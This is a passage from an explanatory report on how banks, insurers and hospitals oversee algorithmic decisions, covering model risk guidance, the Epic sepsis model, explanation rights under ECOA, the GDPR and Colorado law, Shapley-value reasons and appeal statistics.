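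The independent testers then validate the model by examining its design and data and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. Ideally the outcomes come from a later period than the data the model learned from, so testers might check whether a model fitted to loans from 2019–2023 predicts which borrowers from 2024 defaulted. The regulators ask for "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. A junior analyst whose bonus depends on the launch date has little independence and probably little standing.

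Validators may also run a second model, the challenger, on the same applicants without letting it decide anything. If the two models agree on 9,400 of 10,000 applicants, the validators can concentrate on the other 600. Comparing them is especially useful when nobody can fully explain the main model, but less so if both were trained on the same records, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

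After launch, staff keep comparing the model's results with what they expected. The bank should decide in advance which results will trigger action, since a manager who waits to see the figures can usually find a reason not to act. When a result triggers action, staff may adjust the output, refit the model to newer data or replace it.

A named manager has to answer for the model throughout. Many banks divide the work into "three lines of defence". The business unit that uses the model assesses its risks and runs the controls, a separate risk department challenges that assessment, and internal auditors check that both are doing their jobs. This arrangement gives little protection if the manager of the lending business can overrule the risk department whenever sales are weak.

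### Looser American guidance and its British counterpart

SR 26-2 took effect on 17 April 2026. Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks generally, in proportion to their size and use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models |
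| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that produces numerical estimates | Only a "complex" one, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules | A quantitative method whose output may be numbers or something else, such as text |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval | More often for riskier models |
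| If a bank falls short | Examiners could criticise it | No criticism for departing from the guidance | Supervisors can take it up with the responsible senior manager |

American regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe, but an examiner can no longer object just because a bank has ignored the guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

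A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a generative tool that drafts the credit proposal for the same loan. The bank must work out suitable controls for that tool itself. In April the regulators said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

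There is a reasonable case for excluding these tools. A drafted memo has no single right answer to check it against, so the old tests might add a lot of paperwork and little safety. But banks understand these tools less than any others they use, and the exclusion means they also have the least official guidance on them.

British firms have the opposite complaint. Members of the AI Consortium said that frameworks such as SS1/23 often put generative systems in the high-risk category, which makes it hard to apply lighter controls to harmless uses. They suggested taking mitigating factors into account. At the roundtables, though, several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

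The PRA has been discussing the matter with banks. It met 21 firms in October 2025 (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to refine its principles during 2026. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Some firms at the roundtables had asked for examples of good and bad practice, and in October the FCA published a collection of them, *AI in financial services* (2026).

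### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board has tried to set out an approach that financial institutions in any country could use. It published a draft in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the twelve practices. The first four concern the whole organisation, and the other eight concern a particular AI system. The examples below show what each practice might mean for a credit model.

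| Practice | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether software may refuse a loan on its own |
| 2. Governance and accountability | One executive answers for the model |
| 3. AI risk management | Staff enter the model and its weaknesses in the inventory |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Managers revise the controls after a near miss |
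| 5. Risk assessment | Staff estimate who would suffer if the model failed, and how badly |
| 6. Technology selection | The bank asks whether a simple scorecard would do |
| 7. Data governance | Analysts check that income figures are correct and recent |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | The bank chooses a model it can explain, or adds other controls |
| 9. Performance management | Analysts compare predicted with actual defaults |
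| 10. Human oversight | Underwriters decide the cases where an error would do most harm |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Testers try to get false data into the model |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The bank plans for the loss of its data supplier |

None of these practices are binding. The board calls them a menu and expects a small insurer with one low-risk tool to adopt fewer of them than a global bank. After the consultation, it added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

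Human oversight is only one of the twelve practices, which is roughly the weight supporters of system-level control would give it. But an institution can follow all twelve and still make bad decisions, because they don't specify how many errors are acceptable or whose losses matter most.

### How a board's values become a setting

A lender answers part of that question when it chooses a threshold. Let *G* be its gain from a loan that the borrower repays and *L* its loss from a default. The arithmetic of the £5,000 loan then gives a general rule, which is to approve an applicant whose probability of default *p* satisfies:

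*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of £500 and a loss of £4,500, the threshold is 500 ÷ 5,000, or 10%. Suppose the board also counts the harm of a default to the borrower, who may face debt collectors and years of bad credit, and values it at £5,000. The loss becomes £9,500 and the threshold falls to 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%.

If 1,200 of the bank's 10,000 applicants score between 5% and 10%, the board has just refused them all without changing the model or having an underwriter look at a file. If their average risk is 7%, about 84 of them would have defaulted and 1,116 would have repaid.

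The board may want to count the losses of those 1,116 too. Suppose each has to pay £500 more to borrow elsewhere. A repaid loan is then worth £1,000 to the bank and the borrower together, and the threshold becomes 1,000 ÷ 10,500, or about 9.5%. A board that counts the harm of default but not the harm of refusal will lend to far fewer people than one that counts both, though both boards could say they were protecting customers.

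A hospital can set an alert's threshold the same way. If its doctors and nurses judge that the benefit of a timely visit to a deteriorating patient is 19 times the harm of an unnecessary visit, the alert should sound when the probability of deterioration exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

When a board puts a price on a default or a missed patient, anyone who sees its figures can ask why it chose £5,000 and not £2,000. Setting such a price may seem cold, but an underwriter who goes by instinct makes the same trade-off, and nobody can inspect it. Some values, though, are better expressed as prohibitions. The Financial Stability Board suggests that when a board sets its risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk it will accept), it could forbid some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas.

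The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If applicants with a predicted default risk of 10% actually default 15% of the time, a bank that sets its limit at 10% has a limit of 15% in practice.

### Checking for drift

A lender may wait a year or more to learn which new borrowers will default. Until then, it can at least check whether its applicants still resemble those it tested the model on. A common measure of this is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts sort applicants into bands by score and compare each band's share of applicants at launch, *e*, with its share now, *a*. They calculate (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*) for each band, where ln is the natural logarithm, and add up the results.

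| Risk band | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants investigation, and anything higher means a serious shift. This model's PSI is about 0.06, so it passes. But if the bank refuses everyone in the high-risk band, its refusals have risen from 20% to 30% of applicants. The cut-offs are conventions, so a bank that cares about refusals should track them directly.

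The PSI measures only how much the mix of scores has changed. It would have the same value if the shares had moved from 30/30/40 to 20/30/50, which would mean applicants had become safer. A high value may be harmless, for example if an advertising campaign attracted younger customers whom the model scores correctly. The model may also have stopped working even if the PSI is zero. If rents rise sharply, the same kinds of people may apply with the same scores but default far more often.

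To detect that, the bank has to wait for outcomes and compare them with the predictions, as in the example of 110 defaults where it expected 70. It can get an earlier hint from missed payments in the first few months. It should also run the comparison separately for different groups, because a model that overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants and underestimates that of employees can look accurate overall.

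### Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals adopted this kind of control more recently. Many now have an AI committee of doctors, nurses, lawyers and technical staff that decides which tools the hospital may use. A thorough committee works much like a bank's model risk department. It keeps a list of tools, has staff test each new one on local patients with the alerts off before putting it into use, puts a clinician in charge of it and sets a date to review the results.

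The main American guidance came out in September 2025 from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. It is voluntary and covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations said practical playbooks and an optional certification would follow.

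The case that did most to persuade hospitals they needed such checks involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, supplied the model, and hundreds of hospitals had installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

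The model scored a hospital stay with sepsis higher than one without 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Epic's documents had reported 76–83%. At the threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had it. Of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, the model flagged 183 in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

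Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients, as hospitals should before using it. In 2022 Epic revised the model, including its definition of sepsis, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own records.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found another reason why a developer's figures can look better than a hospital's experience. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the Epic model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 53% when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model had partly been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

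Nurses across the country had seen the false alarms, but they couldn't have worked out these percentages at the bedside. In that respect, the case supports system-level control. It also shows how long an organisation can go without exercising that control, since hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone published a large independent test.

The University of Michigan's own committee did act on a different problem when it switched off its sepsis model in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how Covid-19 had filled the wards with feverish patients who did not have bacterial sepsis, which led the model to produce many spurious alerts.

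It isn't clear how many hospitals would notice such a change. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyses a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

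Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" goes too far, because researchers who write up a launch may leave out what the hospital did later. But if clinicians have no regular way to report that a tool has become unreliable, a committee will learn about it late unless it sees the problem in its own statistics.

### What the averages leave out

Critics of system-level control reply that a loan or a course of treatment goes to a particular person, and that a system can meet all its targets while treating that person badly. An insurer may be very satisfied with software that is right about 98% of 300,000 claims, but the software is still wrong about 6,000, and a patient whose claim is among them may be left with an unpaid hospital bill.

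Monitoring can identify some of these people. If a forecasting tool regularly underestimates how long patients who live alone need to stay in rehabilitation, an analyst can find the pattern and the developers can add living arrangements to the data. An analyst won't find a circumstance that affects one patient in 50,000, but a nurse might learn of it in a five-minute conversation.

A more serious difficulty is that organisations tend to measure what costs them money. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general. A bank's accounts show defaults but not wrongful refusals, so a bank could manage its model risk well by the newer definition and still refuse too many people. Laws against discrimination in lending address some wrongful refusals, but not those caused by an error that affects all groups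 equally.

To find its wrongful refusals, a bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally turn down. If a repaid loan gains the bank £500 and a default loses it £4,500, a loan to someone with a 12% risk of default loses £100 on average. Two hundred such loans would cost about £20,000, a small sum for a large lender, and would show whether people with that score really default 12% of the time. But about 24 of the 200 borrowers would probably default, and they would suffer the consequences partly so that the bank could improve its model.

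Supporters of system-level control point out that case review often neglects the individual too. Cigna's doctors reportedly refused claims in 1.2 seconds each, so those patients had a qualified person assigned to them but got no attention from that person. A manager with the money for ten reviewers could instead let software settle the easy cases and give the reviewers an hour for each hard one. This works well as long as the software can identify the hard cases. It will sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong decision, particularly when the file contains false information. If a credit bureau has put someone else's missed payments on an applicant's record, the model will score her as a bad risk, the bank will refuse her, and its monitoring will count her as one more high-risk applicant.

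## The view that the person affected should get reasons and a way to contest

An applicant whose credit record contains a stranger's missed loan payments can spot a mistake that the bank's staff can't, because she knows she never took out that loan. If the bank tells her it refused her because of missed payments, she can get the record corrected and apply again, but if it says only that she didn't qualify, the mistake will probably stay on her file.

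Many consumer advocates and privacy lawyers think organisations should give people reasons for AI decisions and a way to contest them. In their view, the affected person can help oversee the decision and has some advantages over the professionals. She knows facts that aren't in any file, such as why she missed a payment or who can look after her when she leaves hospital. She also cares most about the result, so she may spend a day on her case when an underwriter with 60 files to clear by Friday won't.

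People find errors when they check their records. In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had about 1,000 people go through their own credit reports with a trained helper. About one in five got at least one report corrected. For about one in 20, the errors were serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance.

Reasons also help an applicant whose file is accurate. If she is told that her debts were the problem, she can pay some off before she applies again, instead of guessing what to change.

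The main legal standards differ in who receives an explanation, and some of them give the affected person nothing.

| Standard | Who receives information | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | A refused credit applicant | The main specific reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, though the lender may wait for her to ask for the reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision | How the system used her data to reach the result | Normally within a month of her request |
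| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | The deployer | The system's purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | When the provider supplies the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | An affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After a request, with no fixed deadline |
| HTI-1 health software rule (US) | Users of patient-record software | Who made a predictive tool, from what data, and how well it works | Whenever they look it up, until 28 December 2026 |
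| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | A consumer | That software will play a part and, after a bad outcome, what part it played | Before the decision and within 30 days after it, from 1 January 2027 |

### American credit notices

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary on the regulation says it isn't enough to cite the lender's internal standards or her failure to reach a qualifying score. It also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that she moved too recently.

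If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. The bureau must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider its refusal, so an applicant who gets her record corrected usually has to apply again.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, issued a circular about lenders whose models were too complex to explain. According to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may break the law by using a model whose refusals it cannot explain. A second circular, published in the Federal Register (2024), dealt with the sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. A lender may not tick the nearest reason on the form if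 its model relied on something else.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on complex models, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circular only interpreted ECOA, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models. However, a lender with an opaque model may now worry less about the federal regulator.

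### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result.

A case brought by a woman in Vienna largely settled what explanation the person affected is owed. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the assessment worked and was told little. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it. Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU,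 judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it does not have to disclose the algorithm. Most people would not understand a formula anyway. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

According to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that generally denied access if the answer would endanger a trade secret. The court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

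Together with the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the judgment lets people demand an explanation from the bureau that produced a score as well as from the company that used it. But the right mainly covers decisions that count as automated, so a bank may owe an applicant less of an explanation if an underwriter really decides each case than if software does.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, since it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. On request, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not cover AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a patient could not use it to ask about most diagnostic software. Probably no one can rely on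 it before the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, in December 2027 for the listed uses.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. A bank might learn from these instructions that a credit model is less reliable for self-employed people, but a self-employed applicant has no right to see them.

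### Labels for hospital software

The main US transparency rule for hospital AI was also written for professionals, and the government has just repealed it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies patient-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

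The HTI-1 rule gave developers until the end of 2024 to attach a kind of label to predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of what the label had to state: who developed the tool, who paid for it, what it was and was not for, and what data the developer had trained and tested it on. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 items in all, including how well the tool performed and how the developer would monitor it.

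ONC then proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven others. One revision would drop the labels from the decision support criterion. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC's stated reason was that the labels had not been shown to be clinically useful. The final rule of October 2026, HTI-5, removed only 14 criteria but still abolished the labels. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers no longer have to meet the programme's risk management requirements for the tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional auditor.

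ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Clinicians probably did rarely open the labels, since a nurse on a night shift has no time to read about training data. But most public comments on the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check the software. Those staff can still ask for the same information in a purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a rural hospital with one possible supplier may have to accept whatever information the supplier offers.

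Even under the old rule, nobody had to show patients the label, so a patient who suspected that software had missed her sepsis would have had to get the information from the hospital.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado has done more than most states to give rights to the affected person, though less than it once planned. In 2024 it passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as focused on transparency and consumer rights.

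The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" a decision about lending, insurance, healthcare or several other services. This means the software's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. An underwriter's signature therefore doesn't exempt a decision from the law.

Someone who applies for a loan in Colorado in February 2027 should see a notice that the lender uses software in its lending decisions. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If the lender refuses her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. She may then correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision,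 and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output.

The law has large gaps. The lender has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lenders could use as an excuse not to review small loans. An applicant can correct a fact but not a score, so if she has a false missed payment removed, the lender doesn't have to recalculate her risk unless it also reconsiders the decision. The reviewer must be able to find out the principal factors behind the software's output, but the law doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to them. Borrowers will usually get reasons under ECOA anyway, and a lender can use one notice for both laws if it meets the requirements of each. A patient or policyholder, however, may learn only that software was involved.

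She can't sue under the new law either. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that only the attorney general enforces it and that, until 2030, he must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. He must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and he issued a draft in October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that companies will have almost no time to prepare. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber says this promise isn't binding and wants a delay of at least a year.

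A lawsuit by the AI company xAI, pending when the governor signed the law, could also delay it. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date. California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day.

### How a model's score becomes a list of reasons

All these laws assume that somebody can say why the system reached its result. This is fairly easy with an old-fashioned scorecard, where each fact about the applicant earns points and the total determines the result. Suppose an applicant earns 35 points for the length of her credit history, and people who only just qualified earned 60 on average. She has lost 25 points on that factor. The lender calculates the loss on every factor and reports the largest.

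Under the commentary on the ECOA regulation, the lender may use this method or compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. The two methods can rank the factors differently, so even a simple scorecard can produce two lists of reasons for the same refusal.

In more complex models, one fact can change how much another matters. For example, a hypothetical applicant has two missed payments, £5,000 of debt and an irregular freelance income. The bank lends only to applicants with a default risk below 10%, and its model estimates hers at 17%. The reference applicant has no missed payments, £2,000 of debt, a steady salary and a risk of 3%. To explain the 14-percentage-point gap, an analyst runs the model on every combination of the two applicants' characteristics.

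| Facts taken from the refused applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Missed payments | 9% |
| Debt | 5% |
| Irregular income | 3% |
| Missed payments and debt | 11% |
| Missed payments and irregular income | 9% |
| Debt and irregular income | 11% |
| All three | 17% |

An irregular income matters only to someone with large debts, who has to make repayments in bad months as well as good.

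One way to rank the reasons is to start with the refused applicant and replace one fact at a time, which is the nearest equivalent to counting lost points. Her risk falls from 17% to 9% with the reference applicant's debt, but only to 11% with either no missed payments or a steady salary, so her debt is the main reason.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains of a group among its members, gives a different answer. The analyst starts with the reference applicant and adds the three facts in some order, noting how much each one raises the risk. If debt comes before irregular income, it adds 2 points. If it comes after, it adds 8. The analyst repeats this for all six possible orders and takes each fact's average. With *n* facts, the value for fact *i* is:

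*φᵢ* = (1 ÷ *n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v* is the model's predicted risk, *S* is the set of facts added before *i*, and the sum is over all *n*! orders. Debt comes before irregular income in half the orders, so its value is (2 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5.

| Fact | Drop in risk if replaced alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 6 (to 11%) | **6** |
| Debt | **8** (to 9%) | 5 |
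| Irregular income | 6 (to 11%) | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

By this method, the main reason is the missed payments. A lender could defend that answer by saying that the missed payments add 6 points whatever else is in the file, and that the Shapley values add up to exactly the 14 points the lender has to explain. Replacing one fact at a time gives a total of 20 points because it counts the joint effect of debt and irregular income twice. A lender that named the debt could reply that nothing else would have changed its decision, since without the missed payments the applicant's risk would still be 11% and the loan would still be refused.

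If the law lets the lender choose the method, the lender can pick the one that gives the more convenient reason. The debt is probably the more useful reason for the applicant.

With a counterfactual explanation, the bank would tell her directly that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been £3,000 lower. Software finds such statements by searching for a small change in the data that moves the score past the threshold. There are usually several such changes, and someone has to decide which to report. It should be one she can make, such as paying off debt, rather than one she can't, such as becoming ten years older. The bank may still refuse her once she has paid off the £3,000, because it may have changed its model or threshold by then.

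### How often people appeal, and how often they win

In the United States, health insurance offers better evidence on appeals than credit does, because most patients have a right to appeal, first to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. KFF, a health policy research group, found that insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, refused 19% of in-network claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those refusals, and the insurers upheld 56% of the ones appealed. In the Medicare Advantage figures mentioned earlier, which cover requests made before treatment, about 12% of refusals led to an appeal, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

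Appeal figures do not show that 80% of Medicare Advantage refusals are wrong. The table shows two invented insurers that would report identical appeal figures.

| Per 1,000 refusals | Careful insurer | Careless insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong refusals that patients appeal, and win | 98 | 98 |
| Correct refusals | 900 | 200 |
| Correct refusals that patients appeal, and lose | 22 | 22 |
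| Success rate of appeals | 82% | 82% |

Nearly all the careful insurer's wrongly refused patients appeal, while only about one in eight of the careless insurer's do. The appeal figures alone can't distinguish the two insurers. If patients appeal 120 of 1,000 refusals and 98 of those appeals succeed, the number of refusals that an appeal would overturn could be anywhere from 98 to 978, depending on how many of the 880 unappealed refusals would have been overturned.

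As with the 90% figure in the UnitedHealth case, the true rate is probably well below 80%. But some people with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill to fill in forms or don't know they can. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent a missing document in the meantime. When an insurer rejects an appeal, it is judging its own decision.

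### Objections and replies

Few people appeal, and those who do may not be the ones who most need to. A patient with a persistent doctor, good English and free time during the day can appeal more easily. Critics conclude that appeals mainly correct mistakes about people with these advantages, and let the organisation say that everyone had a chance to contest the decision.

Supporters reply that the number of people who appeal depends on the procedure. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. An organisation can also treat each successful appeal as a report of a fault. If software refused a patient's rehabilitation because it misread a discharge note, the insurer can search for other notes in the same format and reopen those cases. One appeal might then help 400 people who never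 complained. This requires somebody to tell the people who run the software about the result, and an insurer that saves money from unnoticed errors has little reason to do so voluntarily.

The argument for giving people reasons and a way to appeal is much stronger for loans and insurance claims than for monitoring patients on a hospital ward, because a patient whose alert never sounded has no refusal to appeal.

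Critics also doubt that the stated reasons are the real ones. Calculating Shapley values exactly for 20 facts means averaging over more than two quintillion orderings, so software usually estimates them. The software may also feed the model impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and nobody knows whether its outputs for such cases are meaningful. A dishonest developer could build a model that detects these artificial cases and produces acceptable results only for them. If a lender uses a generative model to write the refusal letter, the letter may read well but give the wrong reasons.

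Some unfaithful reasons are easy to catch. If the letter gives debt as the reason, a tester can lower the debt in the file, run the model again and see whether the score improves. A regulator could do this for a few hundred letters. Lenders can avoid much of the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard, in which the points lost are exactly what the model calculated. A simpler model may be less accurate, but if a complex one would prevent only a few more defaults, a bank might reasonably prefer the one it can explain.

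Companies worry that explanations will reveal their methods to competitors. A letter that names four factors reveals very little, but thousands of counterfactuals could help a competitor reconstruct the model. Under the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a court or regulator sees the secret and decides what to disclose. This seems reasonable for a serious dispute, but it is too slow and expensive for an ordinary refused loan. Colorado lets a company withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it has done so.

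People may also use explanations to raise their scores. This does no harm if they do it by becoming safer borrowers. An applicant who pays off £3,000 of debt has less to repay each month. It is a problem when a factor is only correlated with good repayment. If a model favours people who apply from a desktop computer, and the bank discloses this, risky applicants will borrow a computer and the factor will stop predicting repayment. Supporters of disclosure reply that a bank should be wary of relying on such a factor.

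This view is harder to defend in fraud cases. A bank that tells a thief which pattern exposed him helps him avoid detection next time, so Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention and does not require disclosures that would compromise legally required controls on money laundering. If the software mistakenly stops an honest customer's payment, she may therefore get no explanation, even if she needs the money that day.

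## The view that machines should act alone within set limits

When someone pays by card in a shop, the bank has a second or two to decide whether the payment is genuine. No employee could read the customer's history in that time, so software scores the payment for risk and blocks it if the score is above a limit that staff set beforehand. Staff also handle complaints from customers. Reviewing each payment that evening would be too late to stop a thief from leaving with the goods.

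Supporters of autonomous systems think many slower decisions could work the same way. If software is accurate on a narrow task, they want people to set its limits, handle exceptions and check results, but not approve each decision. Compulsory review costs money and makes patients and customers wait. It can also add errors. Suppose software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those but wrongly reverses 2% of the 9,900 correct ones. The reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 198, so the total rises from 100 to 248.

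Supporters also say that without the software, people would often get no decision. A patient who lives three hours from an eye specialist may go without an examination.

Card fraud detection suits this approach unusually well. A customer knows at once if the bank blocks her genuine payment, and she can usually confirm it by text message. If the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, she will probably notice it on her statement. The bank therefore learns about most of its mistakes within weeks and can refund the money, whereas few medical decisions are as easy to check or reverse.

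The bank mentioned earlier shows how much software can do when analysts must approve the fraud rules its AI agent proposes. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though other measures may have contributed. The analysts' approval is important because one bad rule could block thousands of honest customers before anyone noticed the complaints.

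### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels in the retina, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many people with diabetes miss them.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first medical device to make a diagnosis that no clinician has to interpret. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software checks the image quality and prompts staff to retake the photographs if necessary. It then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

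The FDA relied on a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites, and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images. The researchers decided in advance that, to pass, the software had to detect at least 85% of people with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected about 87% and cleared about 91%. It could not get usable images for about 4% of people, so it gave them no diagnosis and they needed an ordinary examination.

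If 1,000 patients took the test and 100 of them had the disease, the software would, at these rates, refer 87 of those 100 along with 84 healthy people. Specialists would see 171 patients instead of 1,000, but 13 people with the disease would go home believing their eyes were fine.

Supporters accept those 13 misses because many of the 1,000 would otherwise not have had an examination. A randomised trial of the system in 164 young people with diabetes, by Wolf and colleagues (2024), supports this argument. This was a research use, since the FDA has authorised the system only for adults. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those the clinic referred to an eye specialist as usual. The trial did not measure whether the examinations saved anyone's sight.

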